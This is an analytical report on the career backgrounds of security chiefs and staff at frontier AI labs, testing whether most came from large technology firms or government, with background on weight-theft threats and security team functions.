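# Where frontier AI labs recruited their security leaders and teams

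## What lab security teams do and how to classify where their staff came from

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each employs security staff to protect its models, and the people and systems around them, from theft and attack. Since 2019, parts of the AI safety community have urged their members to train for this work. The community is made up of people and organisations trying to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good. It has built a talent pipeline of career advice, courses, fellowships and grants to bring people into AI security.

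One claim is that most of the labs' security hires came from large technology firms and government. Checking it requires deciding who counts as security staff and what it means to "come from" somewhere, and neither is obvious.

### What a lab protects, and from whom

A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In a report on securing weights, RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organisation, explained why it put them ahead of a lab's other secrets. The weights are the product of everything the lab spent on computing power, data and better methods for training. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the far cheaper computing power to run the model, plus its architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit), which he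 may be able to infer from the weights. He also escapes any monitoring and restrictions the lab places on its customers.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of what surrounds them. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a lab has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy, and most people who work with the model never need to read the full set. The architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can remember it after leaving. Training methods and source code are also hard to protect. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories and that the shared one does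 not contain the weights. Labs also have to protect customer data, staff and buildings.

RAND defined five security levels, each matched to a more capable class of attacker. According to *Security*, a presentation on data centres and model weights, a lab at level 1 can fend off amateurs, one at level 3 can fend off crime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is for a lab that a state has made a priority target. RAND also listed 38 ways someone might steal weights. Many are ordinary, such as exploiting unpatched software or using a stolen password. Others, such as bribery, extortion, an armed break-in or a spy applying for a job, have little to do with computers. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed considerably about what states can do, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

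In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that people seek jobs there under false identities (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Labs also face attacks from rival companies. US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). Security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's level 3, which is probably good enough against criminals but too weak against a capable state (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

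### The functions of a security department

The fullest description of a lab's security department is an undated guide for job candidates that carries Anthropic's name but is not on the company's website. OpenAI's job advertisements describe much the same division of labour.

Application security staff review the design of software before release, track known flaws until someone fixes them, and run the bug bounty, which pays outside hackers for reporting weaknesses. A related team, developer security, protects the process that takes code from an engineer's editor to the running product, so that nobody can insert malicious code through a third-party component.

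Infrastructure security covers the machines, which at OpenAI range from physical hardware to the storage that holds the weights. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* lists projects that include encrypting checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and isolating networks. Anthropic's hardware specialists work at a lower level, building secure boot chains, in which each component of a server verifies the next before it starts. OpenAI splits similar work between a team for physical servers, described in *Security Engineer, Host Assurance*, and a cryptography team that manages keys, described in *Hardware Platform Security Architect*.

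Identity and secrets staff decide who and what can access each system. They issue and rotate the credentials that protect weights, customer data and training data, both for people and, now, for AI agents that work unattended for hours. Much of the defence against weight theft depends on this work. In its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic ranked the compromise of an insider's device as its highest risk, and its main countermeasures were access that expires and access that needs more than one person's approval.

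Detection and response staff assume that some attacks will get through. They collect activity logs, write rules that flag suspicious behaviour, and investigate and contain whatever is flagged. AI agents have also complicated this job. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Detection and Response* role includes working out how to detect and handle agents operating at scale across the company's systems. Compliance staff, whose field is often called GRC (governance, risk and compliance), make sure the company meets outside rules, such as US health-privacy law, and can prove it.

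Insider risk is the danger that employees or contractors steal, leak or sabotage, and OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised for quite different people to deal with it. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* is for an engineer who tunes detection rules for abuse of access and theft of intellectual property. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* is for an investigator who interviews employees, reads logs and follows up outside threats against staff. A former detective could do much of the Anthropic job but probably little of the OpenAI one, so counting the two roles together would hide a difference in the backgrounds they require.

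Corporate security protects people, buildings and events. In April 2026, Anthropic's vacancies page, *Join our team*, listed roughly two dozen security openings, including a campus security manager, a crisis management specialist and a lead for physical security at data centres. Three of the openings were plain IT jobs. Labs differ in how much of this work they give to one executive. A conference biography published by Databricks, a data company, lists an Anthropic security chief's responsibilities as detection and response, compliance, physical security, engineering and IT, whereas OpenAI has a separate global head of corporate security. "Security hires" at two labs may therefore include different kinds of staff.

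### Teams that outsiders mistake for security

Alignment researchers study whether a model will do what its developers intend. *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind* describes that team's purpose as reducing existential risks from AI systems. Labs would need security staff even if every model behaved as intended, because people would still try to steal the models.

Safeguards teams police what customers do with a model. Anthropic's writes the usage policy, runs automated classifiers that look for violations, and closes accounts, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Threat intelligence, the study of particular attackers, is harder to classify because both safeguards and security teams do it. The work in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) counts as safeguards because the team pursues hackers, some of them suspected of working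 for states, for using Claude against others. The threat intelligence engineer that Anthropic listed among its security vacancies counts as security, although the two jobs draw on similar skills.

A different error is to count national security policy staff and advisers as security staff, which exaggerates the share of security staff who came from government. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former senator and a former deputy director of the CIA, and a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board, as Constantin noted. These people advise or govern the labs but do not run their security.

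Job titles are a poor guide to who does security work. On Anthropic's list, an "Offensive Security Research Engineer" belonged to Safeguards and a "Security Architect" appeared among the sales staff. OpenAI's *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware* is a security post, but it sits in the hardware organisation. Google DeepMind's staff are even harder to classify. Google's *AI Cybersecurity Team Lead, DeepMind* is largely about preventing misuse of models, which is safeguards work. The security unit described in Google DeepMind's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team* relies on "Google Core" for system-level protection, so some of the people who protect DeepMind's systems are ordinary Google employees who would not appear on any list of DeepMind recruits.

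A person's duties are a better test of whether they are security staff than their title or department. Someone counts if their main duty is protecting the lab's own systems, data, people or premises. This test still leaves a gap, because some people who do security work were not recruited for it. In August 2026, for example, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to one source in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

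### The recruiting sources

Nearly all staff can be classified under five sources. The cases that are hard to classify matter more than the definitions, because so few careers are on public record that a handful of these cases can shift a percentage.

| Source | Who belongs to it | Awkward cases |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | People from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta | Someone who moves from Google to Google DeepMind never changes employer |
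| Other companies and start-ups | People from security vendors, consultancies, banks, smaller software firms and rival labs | A move between two labs hides where the person first came from |
| Government and its contractors | People from intelligence agencies, police, armed forces and civilian agencies, and from firms that work mainly for them | Many contractors also have commercial clients |
| Universities | People who come straight from a degree or an academic post | A doctoral student may hold a safety fellowship |
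| Safety community | People who worked for its organisations, or took part in its programmes or groups, before joining or advising a lab | Some people read its forums for years and join nothing |

Four of these sources are kinds of employer. The safety community includes employers, such as research institutes and charities, but it is also an affiliation that a person can hold while working anywhere. A Google engineer who runs an effective altruism group in the evenings therefore belongs in two rows.

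### Three rules and one invented career

Because of that overlap, the same person can land in different rows depending on the rule:

- The last-employer rule classifies a recruit by the organisation he or she left to join the lab.
- The main-career rule goes by the longest job, or by the formative one, where the person learned the trade.
- The membership rule looks only at whether the person belonged to the safety community before joining the lab, whoever the employer was.

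Suppose an engineer joins an effective altruism group as a student, then spends eight years at a signals intelligence agency and two working on cloud security at Google. In her last year at Google she takes an evening course in AI security that a safety charity pays for, and a frontier lab then hires her. She can be accurately classified as a recruit from a large technology firm under the last-employer rule, from government under the main-career rule, and from the safety community under the membership rule.

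Small changes to her career could change how she is classified. If she had left Google for a six-month fellowship at a safety charity and then joined the lab, the last-employer rule would count her as coming from the safety community, even though she gained almost all her skills at the agency and Google. If she had spent five years at Google and four at the agency, her longest job and her formative one would point to different sources, and whoever classified her would have to choose between them.

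The last-employer rule is the easiest to apply because the announcement often names the previous job. The main-career rule better reflects where the expertise came from, but it requires a full CV and some judgement. People who fund training presumably care most about membership in the safety community, which is the hardest of the three to observe. The Databricks biography gives its subject's previous employer, his years there and the work he did, but doesn't mention any ties to the safety community. Such biographies have little reason to mention them, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

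### The claim and the evidence for it

The claim is that large technology firms and government together supplied more than half of the labs' security recruits. Either employer-based rule can test it. The membership rule measures something separate, since a lab could in principle hire nearly everyone from Google and the intelligence agencies while half of those recruits had ties to the safety community. None of the rules measures how much difference the pipeline made compared with what would have happened without it.

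People use this claim to make career and funding decisions. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a listing of jobs and courses for people who want their careers to do good, has listed an Anthropic insider-risk post under "Information security" and marked it as a direct route to impact. A reader who wants such a job has to choose between taking a specialist course now and first working for some years at a large firm or an agency. Funders face the same choice with more money at stake. If the labs hire mainly experienced people from a few big employers, a grant that helps a senior engineer switch may do more than another course for beginners.

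The evidence comes from appointment records, staff biographies, job advertisements, first-person accounts and the records of training programmes. No lab appears to publish a breakdown of its security staff by background. The closest figure covers only size. In May 2024, Anthropic said that about 8% of its employees worked in "security-adjacent areas", which may include people outside the security department. Without a full list of staff, named cases can show that a route into the labs exists, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people took it, since the people with public biographies tend to be senior and are unlikely to be typical of the rest.

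## Appointment records of the security chiefs

Security chiefs are the easiest of a lab's recruits to trace, because trade papers report their moves and conferences publish their biographies when they speak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have had at least seven. Five have careers clear enough to classify: Matt Knight and Dane Stuckey at OpenAI, Jason Clinton and Vitaly Gudanets at Anthropic, and John Flynn at Google DeepMind.

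None of the five left a government job to join a lab. Clinton came from Google and Flynn from Amazon. The other three came from Netflix, the data-analysis company Palantir and a small start-up. Whether most of the chiefs came from large technology firms and government therefore depends on how one classifies Netflix and Palantir.

### OpenAI

Knight joined OpenAI in 2020 as its first security hire, when the company was a small research lab preparing to launch its GPT-3 model, according to the news site Storyboard18 (2026). He had previously co-founded Agitator, a cybersecurity research and development start-up. By August 2024 he ran OpenAI's security, IT and privacy teams, according to Black Hat's *Matthew Knight* (2024), a security conference biography. An older biography, RSA Conference's *Matthew Knight*, lists him as a senior security engineer at Cruise Automation, a self-driving car developer.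 He specialised there in radio protocols and embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices. Neither biography mentions an earlier job running a company's security.

In September 2024, shortly after its chief technology officer left, OpenAI promoted Knight to chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems and data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) reports that OpenAI hired Stuckey a month later to share the post. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* instead gives Stuckey's title as CISO and Knight's as head of security, but both articles describe the two men as working together.

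Stuckey had spent more than ten years in senior security roles at Palantir, over six of them as CISO. Palantir's customers include intelligence agencies, armed forces and private companies. His background is in digital forensics and incident response, which involve finding out how intruders got in and removing them. Digital Watch's *Dane Stuckey joins OpenAI as it boosts security for AI technologies* mentions "both commercial and government roles", which could mean that he once worked for a government or only that he served government clients. He had been at Palantir since 2014, so any government job would have ended at least a decade before he joined OpenAI.

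Storyboard18 called Knight OpenAI's CISO when he resigned in January 2026, but he had almost certainly left that job by then. Fordham University's *Fireside Chat*, an event page that appears to date from 2025, describes him as vice president of security products and a former CISO. The page is not wholly reliable, since it mistakenly gives the event's moderator Knight's title as well. But the newer title fits Storyboard18's report that he had been leading the development of security products, including Aardvark, which uses AI to strengthen software defences. His resignation therefore probably did not leave the job of running OpenAI's own security vacant.

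Stuckey was presumably still CISO in December 2026, but he was no longer the only executive with a large part in protecting the company. Two people quoted in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne said that Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, had recently taken charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. Sottiaux had transferred production engineers to security work in August, and a list of outside appointments does not include internal moves like that.

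### Anthropic

Clinton became Anthropic's first CISO in April 2023, after more than a decade at Google, according to *Jason Clinton*, a biography published by the data-security company Cohesity. In his last job at Google, he led infrastructure security for the Chrome browser, including defence against advanced persistent threats (skilled, patient attackers, usually backed by a state). He had earlier worked on security for Google's Android Pay service and for the process that builds ChromeOS, according to Black Hat's *Jason Clinton* (2024).

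Clinton's career shows that an engineer can learn to defend against state attackers without working for an intelligence agency, because states also target Google. A lab worried about foreign spies therefore does not necessarily have to recruit from intelligence agencies.

Gudanets replaced Clinton as CISO in 2025, and Clinton stayed on as his deputy. The month is uncertain. Hill, in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*, places the appointment after Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings joined Anthropic's board in May 2025. She also writes that Gudanets was Netflix's CISO for nearly four years. He had started there in November 2021, according to his biography for the Billington CyberSecurity Summit, so he must have left by about November 2025. "Nearly four years" suggests that Anthropic appointed him towards the end of that range.

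Before Netflix, Gudanets spent almost 13 years at Google, where he rose to vice president of security engineering. Earlier, he held technology posts at the storage maker SanDisk and the software companies Symantec, VERITAS and Rainmaker. Anthropic was expanding its security team when he arrived, and The Stack reported vacancies in incident response, cloud security architecture, and container and virtual machine security.

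Gudanets was probably still Anthropic's CISO in late 2026. Despite its title, CyberCon's listing for a 16 October conference talk, *Anthropic CISO session with Jason Clinton* (2026), describes Clinton as deputy CISO, which implies that someone else was CISO.

Two other Anthropic jobs could be mistakenly counted as security chief positions. Rahul Patil, the chief technology officer, oversees security along with product, computing, infrastructure and data science, according to Anthropic. He does not count as security staff because security is only one of his responsibilities. He came from the payments company Stripe and had earlier held senior engineering posts at Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Oracle. Anthropic has also advertised for a CISO to advise customers and represent the company at industry events. It wants a former CISO or senior security executive but describes the job as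 "not an operational, internal CISO position", so the person hired will not protect Anthropic's own systems.

### Google DeepMind

Flynn, who goes by "Four", has been Google DeepMind's vice president of security since May 2024. According to SecurityWeek's interview series *CISO Conversations*, he managed Google's security operations team from 2005 to 2011, then became director of information security at Facebook, CISO at Uber and a CISO at Amazon. Google owns DeepMind, so Flynn was returning to a company he had left 13 years earlier. He still counts as an outside recruit because he did not transfer from another part of Google.

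He also volunteered in the Peace Corps, the US government agency that sends Americans to work on development projects abroad, before he worked in security. This has no bearing on whether labs recruit from intelligence agencies or the armed forces, though a search of biographies for any mention of government service would find it.

Ben Laurie and Vijay Bolina have also led security at DeepMind. Bolina had worked at Blackhawk Network, which sells gift cards and payment services, at the incident-response firm Mandiant, and at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works mainly for the US government. He was DeepMind's CISO, whereas Flynn is a vice president. A CISO can report to a vice president, so Flynn's arrival doesn't prove that Bolina left or lost his title. The dates of Laurie's and Bolina's tenures are too uncertain to group them with the other five chiefs, although including them would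 change the count.

### xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Elon Musk's lab, which began as xAI, is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. In October 2026 he said he would rename the unit SpaceXSI (Constantin 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*). According to a profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, one of the lab's security managers was previously director of security at X Corp, which ran the social network X. Before that he spent a decade at the FBI, where his work included counterintelligence. He had also been an intelligence officer in the Marine Corps.

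The profile does not establish that he heads the lab's security, so he is not in the count. If he were included, the last-employer rule would classify him under X Corp and the main-career rule under government. Classifying him under X Corp would be misleading in much the same way as it would be to classify someone who moved from Google to DeepMind under Google, since Musk owned both X Corp and xAI.

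The count below covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It excludes Meta because a security chief there has to protect Facebook and Instagram as well as AI models. SecurityWeek has interviewed Meta's Guy Rosen for the same series as Flynn, but Rosen's appointment reflects the needs of a social media company at least as much as those of a frontier lab. The count also excludes Microsoft, where AI models are one product among many. The results may not hold for Mistral, the French lab, or for newer companies.

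### Counting the chiefs

The table lists the five chiefs in the order in which they joined.

| Chief | Lab and start date | Employer he left | Earlier career | Source under the last-employer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Knight | OpenAI, 2020 | Agitator | Cruise Automation | Other companies and start-ups |
| Jason Clinton | Anthropic, April 2023 | Google | More than a decade at Google | Large technology firms |
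| John Flynn | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Amazon | Google, Facebook, Uber | Large technology firms |
| Dane Stuckey | OpenAI, October 2024 | Palantir | Forensics and incident response | Disputable: other companies, or government and its contractors |
| Vitaly Gudanets | Anthropic, between May and November 2025 | Netflix | Google, Symantec, SanDisk | Disputable: large technology firms, or other companies |

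On the narrowest reading, only two of the five chiefs, Clinton and Flynn, came from large technology firms or government, so the claim of a majority fails. Counting either Netflix as a large technology firm or Palantir as a government contractor would bring the total to three, which is a majority, and counting both would bring it to four.

It seems reasonable to count Netflix as a large technology firm, which makes the total three out of five. It is smaller than Google or Amazon, but it is a large company that depends on its own software, and its security chief faces many of the same problems as theirs. Palantir is harder to classify because it has many government customers and many commercial ones. Agitator could also count as a contractor if government agencies paid for most of its research, although nothing in Knight's biography suggests this.

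The main-career rule gives a firmer answer. Gudanets spent about three times as long at Google as at Netflix, so he counts under large technology firms however Netflix is classified. Clinton and Flynn remain in the same category as before. That puts three of the five chiefs under large technology firms, and this count doesn't depend on how Palantir is classified.

Even this majority would disappear if Bolina came to DeepMind from Blackhawk Network. The last-employer rule would then count him under other companies, and adding him would bring the total to three out of six. Whether there was a majority would then depend on how Laurie was classified.

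The small share of chiefs from government is a more reliable finding. No chief in the table moved directly from an agency to a lab, and at most one came from a government contractor. Bolina's time at Booz Allen Hamilton fits the same pattern, in which labs gain experience of government work by hiring from private companies. If the claim is true of chiefs, it is true almost entirely because of hires from large technology firms.

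The labs also hired a different type of security chief as they grew. Knight, OpenAI's first, had founded a start-up, and Clinton, Anthropic's first, had led one security team within a large company. Flynn, Stuckey and Gudanets had all been CISOs elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic each brought in an experienced CISO above or alongside the chief who had built the department, and both earlier chiefs stayed on.

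A capable engineer without executive experience could become security chief at a lab that was still small, as Knight did. At a lab the size of OpenAI or Anthropic today, that engineer would probably compete with people who have already run security for a company with millions of users. Courses and fellowships can't supply that experience, though they might help someone become an early security hire at a new lab.

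### Directors and advisers from government

Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months before Stuckey arrived. OpenAI said Nakasone would help it understand how AI can strengthen cybersecurity. In November 2026, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as senior counsellor for national security modernisation. He advises the company's leaders on how advanced AI can strengthen national security and explains to its staff what national security institutions need.

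Neither man counts as security staff, since one is a director and the other an adviser. Including them would raise the number of OpenAI's "security leaders" from two to four and add two people who came straight from senior government posts. The two security chiefs came from a start-up and from Palantir.

### How the labs chose them

Little has been published about why the labs chose these candidates over others. Flynn explained why he accepted his job in an interview with SecurityWeek, saying that he had always wanted to help people, that AI was the most important technology in a long time, and that he "just had to drop everything and do it". Many people in the safety community would give similar reasons, but nothing in the interview suggests that he belonged to it. Clinton did have ties to effective altruism.

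The names of the runners-up would be even more useful. If OpenAI's second choice in 2024 was a senior intelligence official, its security chief nearly came from government, but readers couldn't learn that from Stuckey's appointment. Officials may also have turned the labs down, perhaps because they didn't want to move to San Francisco or lose a security clearance. Readers can't tell from a list of successful candidates whether a lab didn't want government recruits or failed to attract them.

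Personal introductions are equally hard to detect. Gudanets and Clinton both worked in security at Google, where they overlapped for at least eight years. Gudanets also moved from Netflix to Anthropic within months of Hastings joining Anthropic's board. Either connection, or neither, could have led to his appointment. If former colleagues recommend one another for these jobs, Google's prominence in the table may partly reflect those contacts, and an equally skilled candidate without them would have had a worse chance.

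## Public biographies of staff below the chief

Trade papers rarely report hires below the security chief. Most public information about these employees comes from the short biographies that conferences, universities and professional associations publish of their speakers and volunteers.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. He was previously a threat intelligence manager at Google, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. One of Anthropic's risk and compliance leads started at the consultancy Deloitte, then worked at the health-data firm Nuna Health, and later ran security and compliance at the telephone-software company Dialpad, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An engineer working on "AI Safety and Security" came from the Google Cloud team that studies threats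 to its customers, according to the Strauss Center, a research centre at the University of Texas.

Of these three, only the engineer joined Anthropic from a large technology firm. None joined from a government job, though the compliance lead had dealt with the US health department about Nuna's security requirements.

### Drawing the sample

A slightly larger sample covers 24 people who work, or have worked, in or close to security below the rank of chief: 12 at OpenAI, nine at Anthropic and three at Google DeepMind. Their biographies come mostly from the websites of conferences, associations and fellowships, and two come from researchers' own websites. Six profiles, all of OpenAI staff, come from The Org and are probably less reliable. This is a convenience sample, so its counts can't be used to estimate percentages for a whole department.

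Klein and others who investigate customers' misuse of models don't count as security staff under the duties test, and neither do most security researchers. The sample still includes both groups, in separate rows, so that readers can compare their backgrounds with those of the people who protect the lab.

"Large technology firm" also needs a definition before anyone counts. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2026) uses a list of twelve "Tech Majors": Alphabet, Meta, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Netflix, NVIDIA, Tesla, Uber, Airbnb, Block and Stripe. SignalFire made the list for a different purpose, so it is not biased towards either answer here. It includes Netflix, which is consistent with the treatment of Anthropic's current chief, and leaves out Twitter, Robinhood and the business-software company ServiceNow.

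The table applies the last-employer rule.

| Function | People | Large technology firms | Other companies and start-ups | Government and its contractors | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate security | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Systems security and compliance | 11 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Security research | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Misuse investigation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

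Five of the 18 people who could be classified came from large technology firms or government, well short of the majority needed to support the claim. None came directly from a university or safety organisation.

Four of the 13 people under "other companies" could be classified differently. Two had worked at Twitter, one came from ServiceNow, and one moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, which is a rival lab but also part of Google. Counting all four as hires from large technology firms would bring that group to nine of 18, or half, and reclassifying one more person would make it a majority. Among the 11 classifiable people in corporate and systems security, who come closest to passing the duties test, two came from large technology firms, or four if Twitter counts as one.

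The sample leaves out policy staff. According to the Aspen Security Forum, Katrina Mulligan, who heads national security in OpenAI's government business, spent more than 15 years in the US defence and justice departments, in the intelligence community and on the National Security Council staff. The forum says Anthropic's head of national security policy also came from the council's staff. Adding these two would double the number of recruits from government.

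It also leaves out two senior people who joined OpenAI together in 2026 to work on its "Cyber efforts", as one of them put it in *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*, an issue of his newsletter tl;dr sec. The phrase could mean protecting OpenAI or building security tools for others. One of the two had been chief technology officer of the security company Secureworks, and earlier CISO at Goldman Sachs, so including him would only have added to "other companies".

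### Corporate security

OpenAI's vice president of corporate security joined the FBI in 1988 and was a supervisory special agent there for more than 20 years. In 2011 he became head of corporate security at LinkedIn. He moved to the online lender Lending Club in 2014 and within a year to Twitter, where he stayed for over seven years before joining OpenAI in 2023. These details all come from a single profile of uncertain origin on The Org, and no employer or conference biography appears to be available to confirm the dates.

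The other four people in the corporate security row also work for OpenAI, and all have a background in policing. According to The Org, one is a former state trooper and FBI agent who went on to Twitter and then founded a consultancy. Another spent thirty years in the police before joining Twitter, and The Org also lists a consultancy he owns, without a date. The least senior of the four went from law enforcement into corporate security at Cisco and two smaller companies, according to The Org.

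Only one of the five seems to have come more or less directly from an agency. He left the FBI in September 2022 after 20 years and started at OpenAI ten months later, according to The Org. He has also worked at a law firm, possibly during those ten months, so OpenAI may not have been his first job after the FBI.

Three of the five had worked at Twitter. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed much of its staff, so experienced people were looking for work just as OpenAI began to grow quickly. They may also have recommended one another. Either way, because all five are from one team, they are weaker evidence of how labs hire than five unrelated hires would be.

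The pattern may not hold at Anthropic. Its equivalent team, Global Safety, Intelligence and Security, covers executive protection, investigations, travel security and crisis management, according to an Anthropic job advertisement. That work would suit former police officers, but no biographies of the team's members have turned up. No biographies of insider-risk staff at the three labs have turned up either, so the idea that former investigators fill those jobs remains untested.

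### Systems security and compliance

Of the six people here whose last employer is known, only the engineer from Google Cloud came from one of the largest technology firms. Those firms face the same attackers as the labs, so one might expect more of a lab's security engineers to come from them.

The rest came from smaller companies. Karthik Rangarajan, who leads product and platform security at OpenAI, was the first security engineer at the share-trading app Robinhood and helped build its security department as the company grew from a start-up into a listed company, according to the course page for SANS's *SEC536*. Another OpenAI recruit came from Robinhood's offensive security team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, according to The Org. An engineer who works on confining OpenAI's agents was previously security lead at Auger and, before that, an application security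 engineer at Palantir, according to the speaker directory Sessionize. The leader of an OpenAI cyber team had co-founded Indent, which sold software for controlling employees' access to systems, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer.

Several of these people had built a security function at a fast-growing company. In a biography published by Databricks, a detection and response engineer at Anthropic describes similar experience as an "early-stage security hire". OpenAI grew from around 1,000 employees to more than 4,000 in about three years, so it may have valued someone who had already led a security team through such growth. A specialist from Google would know more about defending a very large system but might never have had to build a security function.

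Five people in this row could not be classified, more than in all the other rows together. The detection engineer's biography lists tasks from more than 15 years of work but doesn't name the companies. According to the AI Accelerator Institute, a member of OpenAI's security organisation who secures systems for public-sector customers had "roles in software engineering, cybersecurity, and forward-deployed engineering", but it doesn't say where. The finding that smaller companies dominate is therefore weak, because if all five had come from large technology firms, those firms would account for six of the 11 people in the row.

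### Security research

Researchers are the most academic group. At least three of the five have doctorates, and two of them held postdoctoral posts, but none went straight from a university to his current lab.

The last-employer rule leaves out the universities where staff trained if they later worked elsewhere. For example, it records the researcher who went from Google DeepMind to Anthropic only as a move between labs. He finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 and worked at Google Brain, then at Google DeepMind, according to the podcast TWIML. By March 2026 he was at Anthropic and giving a talk on using Claude to find flaws in the Linux kernel, according to wkandek's conference notes (2026).

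At Google DeepMind, one of the three people in the sample transferred from inside Google and two came from outside. The transfer was Elie Bursztein, who leads research on AI for cybersecurity. He joined Google in 2011 and DeepMind in 2023, according to his website. Google merged Brain into DeepMind that year, so his move may have been part of a reorganisation. If he doesn't count as a recruit, the total from large technology firms and government falls to four of 17.

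According to MATS, a fellowship for AI safety research, one of the outside hires had co-founded a team on robust and verified AI at DeepMind, then founded an AI security research team at ServiceNow before returning to DeepMind. The other leads research in DeepMind's Frontier & AGI Security Group. According to his website, he came from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and had built the Defense Department's AI "red team", which attacks AI systems to test them. He also co-created ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack machine-learning systems. Government-funded work gave him specialist experience that few companies could have offered at the time.

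Ordinary Google staff protect some of DeepMind's systems, so Google's security leaders are also relevant. *Royal Hansen, VP of Engineering, Google*, a biography on the US Congress website, describes the executive who until recently led Google's privacy, safety and security team. He began at @stake, a security start-up, and then worked for American Express, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Fidelity. He is outside the sample, but his career illustrates that banks also train people to defend systems against determined attackers.

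### Misuse investigation

Misuse investigators need to recognise fraud, hacking and propaganda among millions of ordinary users, and internet companies have employed people to do this for years. Klein did such work at Coinbase. OpenAI's principal investigator previously led threat intelligence at Meta. Before that, he worked at Graphika, a firm that analyses online influence campaigns, and co-founded a digital forensics laboratory at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. OpenAI's *Virtual Event* credits him with helping to expose foreign interference in elections.

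The third person, Anthropic's cyber threats policy manager, held security roles at SpaceX and Apple and in the US government, according to the California State Assembly. Its biography of her gives no dates, so Anthropic could have recruited her from any of the three.

### The same careers under the main-career rule

The last-employer rule puts the vice president from the FBI under other companies, because he left Twitter to join OpenAI. The main-career rule puts him under government, because he spent about 23 years at the FBI and 12 in companies, and he learned the trade at the FBI. Describing him as a recruit from the FBI would be misleading, since he had left it 12 years before joining OpenAI, but calling him a recruit from Twitter omits the experience that presumably got him his first corporate job.

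One security researcher at OpenAI was a computer scientist at the National Security Agency, then founded and led the security firm Immunity, and joined OpenAI in 2024, according to the national-security publication Lawfare. Under the last-employer rule, he is classified under other companies. His classification under the main-career rule is unclear, because his longest job was probably at Immunity but his formative one was probably at the agency.

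Thirteen of the 18 classifiable people have a reasonably clear main career. Five worked mainly for government or its contractors, three for large technology firms and five for other companies. The first two groups account for eight of the 13, compared with five of the 18 under the last-employer rule. Two of the five people with unclear careers would also have to belong to those groups for them to make up a majority of all 18.

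Most of the difference comes from corporate security, where four of the five people spent most of their careers in policing or the FBI. Without the corporate security row, four cases support the claim, five contradict it, and four are unclear. The sample therefore supports the claim only if long-past government jobs count, and that support depends heavily on one OpenAI team.

### Workforce data

A study of thousands of employees would be much better evidence than 24 biographies. Several companies sell data on that many employees, mostly compiled from online professional profiles, but no published study appears to report where labs' security staff came from.

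Across OpenAI as a whole, Google supplied about a quarter of hires, and Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together supplied nearly half of those from the last three years, according to a Business Insider analysis quoted in Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*. TalentProfile attributes the data to Live Data Technologies, a workforce-intelligence firm. By contrast, of the 11 OpenAI security hires in the sample with a known last employer, only the investigator from Meta came from one of those four firms.

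The 11 are not a random sample, and five of them belong to the corporate security team. If they had been drawn at random from a workforce in which 48% came from the four firms, the chance that at most one came from those firms would be less than 1%. Without the corporate security team, one of the remaining six came from the four firms, and the chance of at most one would be about 13%. It is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI's security engineers come from the four firms less often than its other staff do, but the evidence is thin.

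SignalFire (2025) named Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Stripe as the main sources of talent for AI labs, and found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Its employment data came from people's LinkedIn profiles, a method that suits most engineers. SignalFire did not count security staff separately, and the method would probably work badly for them anyway, because someone who has worked for an intelligence agency may leave it off a public profile.

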